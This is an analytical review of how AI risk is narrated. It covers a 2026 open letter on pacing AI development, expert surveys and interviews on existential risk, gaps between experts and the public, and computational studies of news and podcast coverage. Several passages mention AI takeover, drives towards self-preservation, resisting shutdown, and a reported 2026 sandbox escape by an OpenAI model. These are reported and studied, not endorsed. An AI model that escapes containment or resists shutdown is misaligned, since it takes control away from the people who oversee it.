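Typologies based on published texts should also work on later texts. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, several of his Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

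The letter opens with the acceleration storyline. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, who endorsed the letter, quotes its first sentence, which says that AI could bring "a dramatically better future" but that this isn't guaranteed. The letter then turns to loss of control, saying that AI companies may be close to automating their own research and that nobody knows how much this would speed up development. Reece (2026) quotes the sentence that joins the two storylines, which says that "to realize AI's potential", society may need "the option to buy time". The letter thus presents restraint as a way to achieve abundance, while Andreessen treats it as an enemy of abundance.

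The letter's story also has no villain. The signatories blame competitive pressure, which makes the people who build the dangerous systems seem more trapped than guilty, and they cast the US government as the possible hero. MIRI judges these developers more harshly, saying that they are "not approaching this problem in an effective and serious way". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as one in which "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. This may well describe the AI industry accurately, but it also excuses each company for continuing.

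Amodei's writing combines the storylines in a similar way. In a 38-page essay from January 2026, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on before publication, he warned of civilisation-level damage and called what was coming "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". If the passage is inevitable, people can only decide how fast to go through it, which gives him reason to want a way to slow AI development, whereas MIRI wants a way to stop it. Quartz counted twelve uses of his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and read the essay as both a threat assessment and "a positioning statement".

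Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* begins with the Hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings*, who struggle to rouse the slow, tree-like Treebeard to defend his forest against an army that is cutting it down. Amodei compares the speed of AI to that of the Hobbits and the slowness of politics to that of Treebeard. A critic of his company might compare it to the army.

"We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay he published in September 2026, made more definite proposals. According to the news agency ANI, it called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. The companies were therefore willing to make one seemingly demanding promise without a treaty, but slowing down still depended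 on everyone agreeing.

Each of these texts combines two storylines. Together, the people behind them look more like a discourse coalition, since they share a phrase but may have different reasons for using it. A company ahead of its rivals, for example, would lose less from a slowdown that bound everyone. Politicians use the phrase too. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated efforts to pace the frontier were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe" and called on the companies to agree on a framework immediately.

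That is a much stronger demand than the employees made. In their letter, they asked for an option that society "may need", whereas the legislators want the companies to act now. Each group also expects someone else to begin, since the employees asked Washington to help build the tools and the legislators asked the laboratories to reach an agreement among themselves.

The letter is some evidence against the 2023 argument that companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation. Its signatories asked for a way to restrain the kind of work they do themselves, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But the request committed the companies to nothing in the short term. It also concerned automated AI development, not the systems that employers and police forces already use, so someone who believes the present-harm storyline could still say the letter left out the most urgent problems. How the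 companies respond to a specific limit that would cost them money would be better evidence of their motives.

People who oppose a slowdown don't fit one storyline either. A digest by the Improve the News Foundation lists three of their arguments: that the case for a pause rests on "stacked premises" that real systems have already disproved, that defences against misuse require hands-on experience, and that governments shouldn't regulate what nobody has built. People who make the argument about defences accept that AI is dangerous but conclude that stopping would make it more dangerous. Their reasoning has little in common with Andreessen's praise of growth, though both lead to the same policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss a 2025 US executive order that gives another reason not to slow down, the need to "retain global leadership" in AI. They treat the order as accelerationist and nationalist.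 The main danger in its story is a rival country, which none of the four storylines includes.

These difficulties were predictable from the way researchers chose the original texts. Selecting one manifesto from each camp makes the camps look separate and leaves out people who borrow from two of them. In a fairer test, researchers would collect everything that a set of company heads, campaigners and officials published over several years. Coders with different views would then sort it by character, cause and remedy without knowing who wrote it. The results would show whether Amodei's mixture is typical of people who build AI and worry about it.

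Such a study could also follow what happens to the phrase "pace the frontier". Like the Dutch storyline about "transitions", it is vague enough to be widely useful and easily co-opted. It doesn't specify how fast, who decides or what happens to a company that refuses. Its users will have to answer those questions if they want a law or a treaty, and their answers would show how much they agree on.

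## What experts say in interviews and surveys, and how the public differs

Most people who work on AI have never written a manifesto or signed an open letter, so researchers have to ask them what they think. The results depend heavily on whom they ask and how. Surveys of AI researchers have supported both the claim that hardly any of them consider extinction their biggest worry and the claim that half of them see a real chance of it.

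### Two sets of interviews

*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports on 25 online interviews from the summer of 2020 with scholars in fields such as computing, literature, education and AI ethics. The interviewers asked which stories people usually tell about AI, who tells them, how far the stories differ from reality, and which stories are missing.

The scholars thought the usual stories about AI went to extremes. AI solves every problem or has magical powers in the hopeful stories, while in the fearful ones it overtakes humanity or threatens the listener's own job and safety. The scholars blamed the media, science fiction writers and large technology companies for these stories, and one described "a little bit of a 'story crisis'". They wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI, such as gardening, care for the elderly and tracking bird migration,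 and more storytellers from outside Silicon Valley.

One participant with very poor eyesight was eager for self-driving cars, while their partner hated the idea. They had presumably heard similar stories about robots, so the difference probably came from what each stood to gain and how much each trusted computers.

The interviews are dated, having taken place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Almost all the participants thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one scientist called the idea that AI could substitute for people "absolute nonsense", a remark that seems much less credible now. The question about missing stories also assumed that some were missing. Chubb and her colleagues acknowledge that they studied what scholars believed about AI stories rather than the stories in circulation. The scholars' complaint that such stories mislead the public is therefore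 only an opinion about the public.

Between March 2023 and February 2024, another interviewer spoke to 17 AI safety experts, including researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and heard almost the opposite. He asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how it would most likely happen. The most common answer was a takeover by an AI whose goals didn't match human ones. Some rejected the assumptions behind that story and were more afraid of instability, extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Many expected the first human-level AI to be a larger version of existing language models, though a few thought it would take a breakthrough. They also disagreed about which mistakes their field had made, with different people naming too much reliance on theory, insularity and calls for a pause.

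All 17 interviewees already took the danger at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI took part, although several interviewees criticised it. The answers show what part of the field thought in the year after GPT-4 came out. The interviewer also asked how a catastrophe would happen, so it isn't surprising that people told him stories.

Both groups could reasonably claim to be experts on AI, but one consisted largely of academics who studied AI's place in society, and the other of people who had chosen to work on preventing a disaster. This difference probably explains more of the contrast than the years between the interviews do.

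### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements and found two patterns in their answers.

People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to think that advanced systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. In narrative terms, they disagreed about whether AI can be a character. Unlike a story about a tool, a story about an agent doesn't need a human villain, or even a careless user, and the five nanotechnology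 narratives don't include a story of this kind.

The patterns describe answers, and the same person can give answers that fit both. Before they read anything, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. These figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

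Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Another was "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this idea, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

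Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. His data fit the reverse explanation equally well, that sceptics don't know the research because they are sceptical. People who worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, while people who find the subject unconvincing stop reading before they reach its technical terms.

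The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the project. They knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they alone could have produced a good part of this correlation. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and he acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

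He also ran a small test of whether information changes minds. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read. Three warned of dangers from technology, and the fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and he found no clear evidence that any passage had an effect. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of familiarity. A better test would follow students from before they encounter these ideas until well afterwards, including those who lose interest.

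### Three per cent

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a much larger group. In June and July 2024, researchers at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part, and they kept 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

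O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth at 3.4%, or about 126 people. They present this as a corrective to a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence.

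*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) is the main coder's own account of reading thousands of answers. She agrees that the extinction story misrepresents most researchers, but adds that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Those answers were coded separately (4.0%), as were answers about superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with the 3%, these categories total up to 12%, more than any single category, though the total would be lower if some answers had two of these labels. Merging "malicious use" and "misuse" in the same way gives up to 20.5%. Existential risk therefore wasn't the leading worry either way, but it looked smaller because the coders split the answers into 51 categories, which would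 have held only about 2% each if the answers had been evenly spread.

The claim about normal technology is harder to accept. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, although the survey did not define the term. Researchers who thought it inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The loss-of-control and acceleration storylines share the premise that very powerful AI is coming, and researchers who accept that premise seem more open to both.

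Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey, and more than three quarters of the final sample worked in universities or research organisations. The answers are also more than two years old, which is a long time in this field.

### How the question changes the answer

In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of them put it at 5% or more. This sounds as if it contradicts the UCL result, but both could be true of the same people. Imagine 100 researchers with these views:

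| Number of researchers | Chance they give to extinction from AI | Greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | Extinction |
| 47 | 10% | Misuse, jobs or misinformation |
| 50 | 1% | Misuse, jobs or misinformation |

When asked for their greatest worry, 3% of AI researchers say extinction. But when asked for a probability, half of them give extinction at least a 10% chance, and the average is 6.1%. Without misquoting anyone, one newspaper could report that AI researchers aren't worried about extinction, and another that half of them see at least a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone.

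The 47 researchers in the middle can hold their views without contradiction. They may think that misinformation is certain and already here, while extinction is unlikely and not something they can do much about. Conversely, a person who gives extinction a 1% chance may still name it as her greatest worry because there would be no recovering from it. We therefore can't infer one answer from the other.

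The wording can also affect who replies. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited. He read the questions, thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and declined. According to Scientific American, he objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. If many researchers with his views also declined, the survey overstated researchers' concern, even if every respondent answered honestly.

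O'Donovan and colleagues go further and say that such questions show very little about how much researchers differ. That seems too harsh, since a wide spread of probabilities is itself a sign of disagreement. Their own question asked for only one worry, so it missed everyone's second-greatest, and people may answer an open question with whatever has been in the news.

Estimates also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. The paper's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion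 in financial losses. The second is much easier to reach, which may be part of why this result looks far more alarming than the UCL one. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025 alone, so if the threshold counts total losses over five years, a wave of AI-assisted fraud might meet it without any deaths.

### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, bringing them together should reduce their disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried this with 22 people in an "adversarial collaboration", a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

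The institute recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI, mainly through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement. It brought them together with 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments on world politics. For eight weeks, both sides read, made forecasts, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the typical concerned participant.

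At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, so the concerned median was still more than 160 times as high. Much of the change had little to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

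Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The two sides also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could operate on its own and resist attempts to shut it down. On average, they could expect the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points.

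The discussion exposed a difference in background views. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. This is a short story with a villain, victims and an ending, whereas the sceptics' assumption is closer to a rule about which stories to believe. The stories may have led participants to their numbers, or participants may equally have chosen the comparison that suited a conclusion they had already reached.

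The two sides agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. The institute counted an event as an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out, or collapsed to a tiny population or economy for at least a million years. When it asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a large fall in population or lasting misery, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many sceptics also found their own low estimates worrying. One of them thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as to a 25% chance.

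The institute chose the study's 22 participants because they disagreed, so the results can't show how often discussion changes minds in general. People with less fixed opinions might have changed their views more.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists answered questions in May and June about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI is still a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figure is 10%.

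These numbers aren't comparable with the 20% and 0.12% from 2023, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population, and an AI could take permanent control without killing that many people. But these numbers do suggest that much of a person's estimate of the risk depends on how fast AI improves, which is an earlier part of the story.

They also differ from the views of people who work on the problem full time. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. This sample probably leans toward higher estimates, because people who think the risk is negligible don't usually go to such summits.

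Superforecasters are no longer consistently more sceptical than experts about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters also expected artificial general intelligence slightly earlier than experts did, in 2047 rather than 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

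In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts predicted how AI would score on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI's progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given the actual results chances of only 7% to 20%, while experts had given them 21% to 44%. These results give some support to people who expect rapid progress, but they don't show whether a very capable AI would be dangerous.

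In an earlier round of LEAP, panellists predicted what share of their fellow panellists would say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030, and the average expert said 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) notes that the institute corrected the report after readers objected. A panellist who was certain of rapid progress could still answer 23% if she thought most of her colleagues would fail to recognise it.

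### Where experts and the public differ

Many members of the public seem to doubt that AI will bring either disasters or benefits. Members of the public in LEAP gave a 35% chance of a major harmful event by 2050, about half the superforecasters' figure. Yet only 42.0% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. They also expected AI to be a less important technology than experts did.

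Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who worked on AI, most of them also in Germany. Each participant saw 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, and gave separate ratings for how likely, how risky, how useful, and how good or bad each outcome would be. Most polls mix these questions together. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, on which zero is the midpoint, not a 50% probability.

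| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood (experts) | Likelihood (public) | Value (experts) | Value (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| drives cars independently | +60 | +69 | +50 | +4 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +3 | −34 |
| supervises our private life | +61 | +56 | −67 | −51 |

Experts and the public agreed that losing control of AI would be bad, but the public leaned towards expecting it and the experts leaned towards not expecting it. Evidence about what AI can do and how well its makers control it could in principle narrow this disagreement about likelihood.

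Experts and the public both expected self-driving cars and job losses, but they valued them differently. Experts liked the cars far more than the public did and were roughly neutral about the job losses. Explaining how AI works won't settle whether it is good for a driver to lose his job. Experts also rated AI as less likely to threaten their own careers than the public did, which may have made it easier to be neutral. The two groups largely agreed that surveillance was both likely and bad.

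The row about destroying humanity needs more caution. Experts gave much more extreme answers than the public in both columns, so the public appears to think extinction both more likely and less terrible. Brauner and colleagues write that the public was more negative about AI destroying humanity, but the scores in their appendix show the reverse. Many Germans probably stayed near the middle of the scale because they were unsure or found the statement absurd, rather than because they were unconcerned about extinction. This would also have raised the public's average rating for likelihood. The experts' average for each statement also comes from only about 25 people, because each person rated just 15 statements.

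The same habit can't fully explain the gap over loss of control, where the two groups were on opposite sides of the midpoint. That gap doesn't contradict LEAP's finding that the public expects fewer disasters than experts do. A faulty control system at a power station could cause an event with 50 deaths, and LEAP's forecasters thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes. Experts might find such accidents easy to imagine because they know how these systems fail, while the public may find it easier to imagine a machine that escapes because they know that story. The two surveys also covered different countries and periods and used different scales, so this explanation is only a guess.

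Researchers and the British public seem to disagree mainly about AI's benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with a 2023 survey of the British public and found that 87% of researchers, but 57% of the public, thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks. Over a third of the public, but less than 1% of researchers, didn't believe AI could have a positive effect on people's lives. Yet both groups picked the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year after the public, but these differences probably don't explain such a large gap over benefits.

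People can also see great benefits and great risks at the same time. In a study by Bao and colleagues that the UCL team summarises, 41% of AI scientists took this view, compared with 21% of the public. A question about whether the risks outweigh the benefits would not reveal that. In a newer British survey reported by the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (2025), detecting cancer was among the most popular uses of AI, but 64% of respondents worried that doctors would rely on it too much and lose their professional judgement. The benefits outweighed the concerns for only three of the uses in that survey, compared with five out of six in an earlier one.

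The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025) found that AI researchers tend to attribute public objections to ignorance (the deficit model). The researchers also preferred to involve the public "downstream", once a technology is on its way into use, rather than "upstream", when people decide what to build. The nanotechnology groups complained of something similar when they said they had been kept in the dark. Late consultation will especially irritate a public that disagrees with experts about the value of AI and not just about the facts.

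### What closed questions leave out

A survey respondent who ticks "likely" beside "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" may be thinking of a machine that copies itself across the internet, or of a company too rich for any government to regulate. Because the survey item doesn't ask who lost control or why, people with either scenario in mind would give the same answer, even though they would want different laws.

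Written answers preserve some of the respondent's storyline. One researcher in the UCL survey was worried about "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", and said he wasn't worried about a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 or Skynet. One of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing risk was not "evil AI destroying humanity" but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Both kept a familiar plot but replaced the villain. A closed question about whether AI is dangerous would group them with the people they disagreed with. Even the UCL coders, who had the full text, put the first answer under "malicious use", a category whose description mentions criminals and members of the public but not armies or companies.

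Written answers can also show that someone recognises a story and rejects it. After reading one of Field's passages, a respondent complained that it contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Survey designers could ask people for a probability and then for a description of how the event would come about, who would be responsible and what might have prevented it. LEAP already does part of this by collecting written reasons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Some expected a smaller disaster to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others didn't assume it would.

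## Computer-assisted studies of news, podcasts and online text

The UCL team sorted 3,718 short answers by hand. Three million newspaper articles or a million tweets are too many to sort this way, so researchers use software to find relevant passages and sometimes to label them. This gives them far more text than any focus group could produce, and most of it comes from people who weren't talking to a researcher. But stories are hard to count because the villain may appear in the first paragraph and the victims in the last, and software that handles one word or sentence at a time won't connect them.

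### What each method keeps of a plot

A short story about AI might describe a company that hurries to beat its rivals, ignores engineers' warnings and loses control of its AI, harming everyone else.

The simplest method is to count words. A search for "lost control" near "AI" might find this story, but it would also find a report that a minister had lost control of a debate about AI, and it would miss a version in which the machine "got away from them". Sentiment analysis adds up pleasant and unpleasant words. It would correctly score the story as negative, but might give the same score to an article about a chatbot that insults customers. Neither method records who did what or why.

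Topic models group words that tend to occur together. Older ones ignore word order, so they treat "the company ignores its engineers" much the same as "the engineers ignore their company". Newer ones turn words into lists of numbers, as Cheng and colleagues did with metaphors, and look for clusters of words that people use in similar contexts. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) applied a newer model to tweets about AI. They labelled one cluster "Existential Risk", and the five words or phrases nearest to its centre were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". The cluster shows that people were discussing where AI might ultimately lead, but it mixes opposite outcomes, such as "utopia" and "wipe out".

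Frame semantics preserves more, because it records who does what to whom in each sentence. In this branch of linguistics, a frame is a type of situation with a set of roles, which is different from Entman's sense of the word. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, give the example of a question about why artists are warning against AI-generated images. The word "warning" signals a Warning frame, in which the artists are the speaker and the use of the images is the topic. Software can label thousands of sentences this way, but it loses the links between them. In the story about the company, it could find a warning in one sentence and a loss of control in the next, but it would miss that the company lost control because it ignored the warning.

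A large language model can read a whole article and describe its characters, causes and moral in ordinary words. This captures more of the plot than other computer-assisted methods do, but the model can also add elements that aren't in the article. For example, a model trained on many stories about reckless companies might identify a villain in an article that doesn't blame anyone.

### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

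Fast and Horvitz (2016) used software mainly to find passages for people to read in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They took every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million *New York Times* articles published since January 1986, which gave them just over 8,000 paragraphs. They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, 15 cents a time to read them. Three workers judged how relevant each paragraph was, how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was loss of control, with Skynet as an example.

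Coverage of AI fell in the late 1980s, when the technology disappointed its backers, and rose sharply from 2009. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years studied, but the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Worries about jobs and hopes for healthcare also grew.

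The evidence for the tripling is limited. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so the figure for the 1980s must come from very few articles. A worker could also apply the label to a paragraph that mentioned Skynet only as a joke. The study ends six years before ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest, but it suggests that the loss-of-control storyline was spreading in a major newspaper well before most people had used a capable chatbot.

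Although the paper's title refers to the public, newspaper articles show what journalists wrote rather than what the public thought. To test whether other people followed the same trend, Fast and Horvitz trained a simple program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. Talk of losing control became more common there too. The matching trends don't show whether Reddit's users picked up the idea from the news, from films that journalists had also seen, or from progress in AI itself.

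### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without paywalls, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. A program labelled the semantic frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

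The number of articles rose from 132 to 842 a month, a little over sixfold, although the researchers call the increase tenfold in the paper's abstract. The share of Warning frames roughly tripled. Frames about making statements and holding high office also became more common, which the researchers interpret as a sign that experts and leaders played a larger role.

The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Some of this modest increase may have come from articles mentioning AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8), which gave each article more chances to contain such a frame.

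A much larger change appeared when two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences from before ChatGPT and 64% of those from after. The other reader's figures were 31% and 67.5%. In the remaining sentences, AI countered the danger or the sentence was neutral. The automatic count had missed most of this change because a sentence about AI detecting fraud and one about AI committing fraud can contain the same danger frame.

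Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses, such as fraudulent emails and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count. A mention of "the dangers of AI" that names no victim or event is barely a story, so a more worried press was not necessarily telling more stories about catastrophe.

A story can cast AI as a villain only if it treats AI as a character. Sentences in which AI thought, knew or said something fell from 3.22% of the total to 2.33%, which is surprising because journalists had just gained a chatbot they could quote. But this count covers only sentences that use the word "AI" for the one thinking or speaking. When journalists wrote about ChatGPT by name, they often gave it a part in a conversation, such as answering a request, so the fall may simply reflect a switch from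 "AI" to "ChatGPT".

Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused these changes, and a comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of its launch from that of other events that winter and spring. They also criticize most earlier research for relying on American and British newspapers. More recently, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines national and political variation in the coverage of AI risks, and the subtitle of *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) refers to a "cautionary bias" in North American news narratives. If this bias exists, anyone who studies only North American news will overestimate how often news stories about AI carry a warning.

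Coverage of the 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox would be a harder test for these methods. Phrases such as "lost control" would presumably become more common, but many articles would be reporting an event rather than predicting one, so a higher count wouldn't show that journalists had become more attached to the storyline.

### Extracting arguments from a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to do most of the reading. They studied 491 of the 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* released between April 2018 and March 2026, in which scientists, entrepreneurs and others typically talk for two or three hours.

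Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, worked independently, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. The process had six steps:

1. The models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. They listed each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest had left unsaid.
3. They labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a value or a definition.
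4. They sorted the conclusions by topic, and into optimistic, neutral and pessimistic ones.
5. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and asked whether the same person could hold both. If so, the pair didn't count as a disagreement.
6. For the remaining pairs, they looked for premises that contradicted each other. They labelled each clash by type and decided whether it was a "root" or would disappear if the speakers settled another clash.

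This produced 1,943 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues then concentrated on three debates: existential risk, jobs, and what AI will do to human relationships.

In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun says that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says that nobody can control a superintelligence forever. The models found seven clashes between them, three of which were roots. Neither speaker thought extinction was acceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether people's past success in finding countermeasures to new technologies is any guide when a mistake could be final.

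To see which types of premise speakers disagreed about most often, relative to how often they used them, the researchers compared each type's share of the clashes with its share of all premises. If 29% of the premises are about causes, about 29% of the clashes should be too, unless people are especially likely to disagree about causes. The table gives percentages of root clashes, with the share of premises in brackets.

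| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1 (28.6) | 37.8 (29.0) | 42.3 (24.0) |
| Forecast | 25.7 (10.7) | 47.8 (18.9) | 10.7 (12.1) |
| Fact | 19.0 (38.6) | 7.5 (33.8) | 6.9 (34.2) |
| Value | 11.1 (16.6) | 6.7 (15.8) | 33.4 (25.6) |

On existential risk and jobs, then, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about predictions and causal claims, and rarely about present facts. That may be partly because speakers like to begin from facts nobody disputes. Yampolskiy, for example, begins from the fact that a perpetual motion machine is impossible.

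In the debate about relationships, Eugenia Kuyda, who develops companion chatbots, argued that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute that, but he thought real human contact was better. More measurements of loneliness wouldn't settle this disagreement. Clashes over values made up a third of the total in this debate, compared with about a tenth or less in the other two. But people also mention values more often when they talk about relationships, and after accounting for that, the excess wasn't statistically significant. Nor was the smaller excess of clashes over definitions, such as what counts as a genuine human connection. Both results come from just 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so they are suggestive at best.

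In the fifth step, 82% of the pairs on existential risk contradicted each other, compared with only 26% of the pairs on relationships. On relationships, for example, an optimist who says chatbots comfort lonely people and a pessimist who says companies will use them to manipulate children can both be right.

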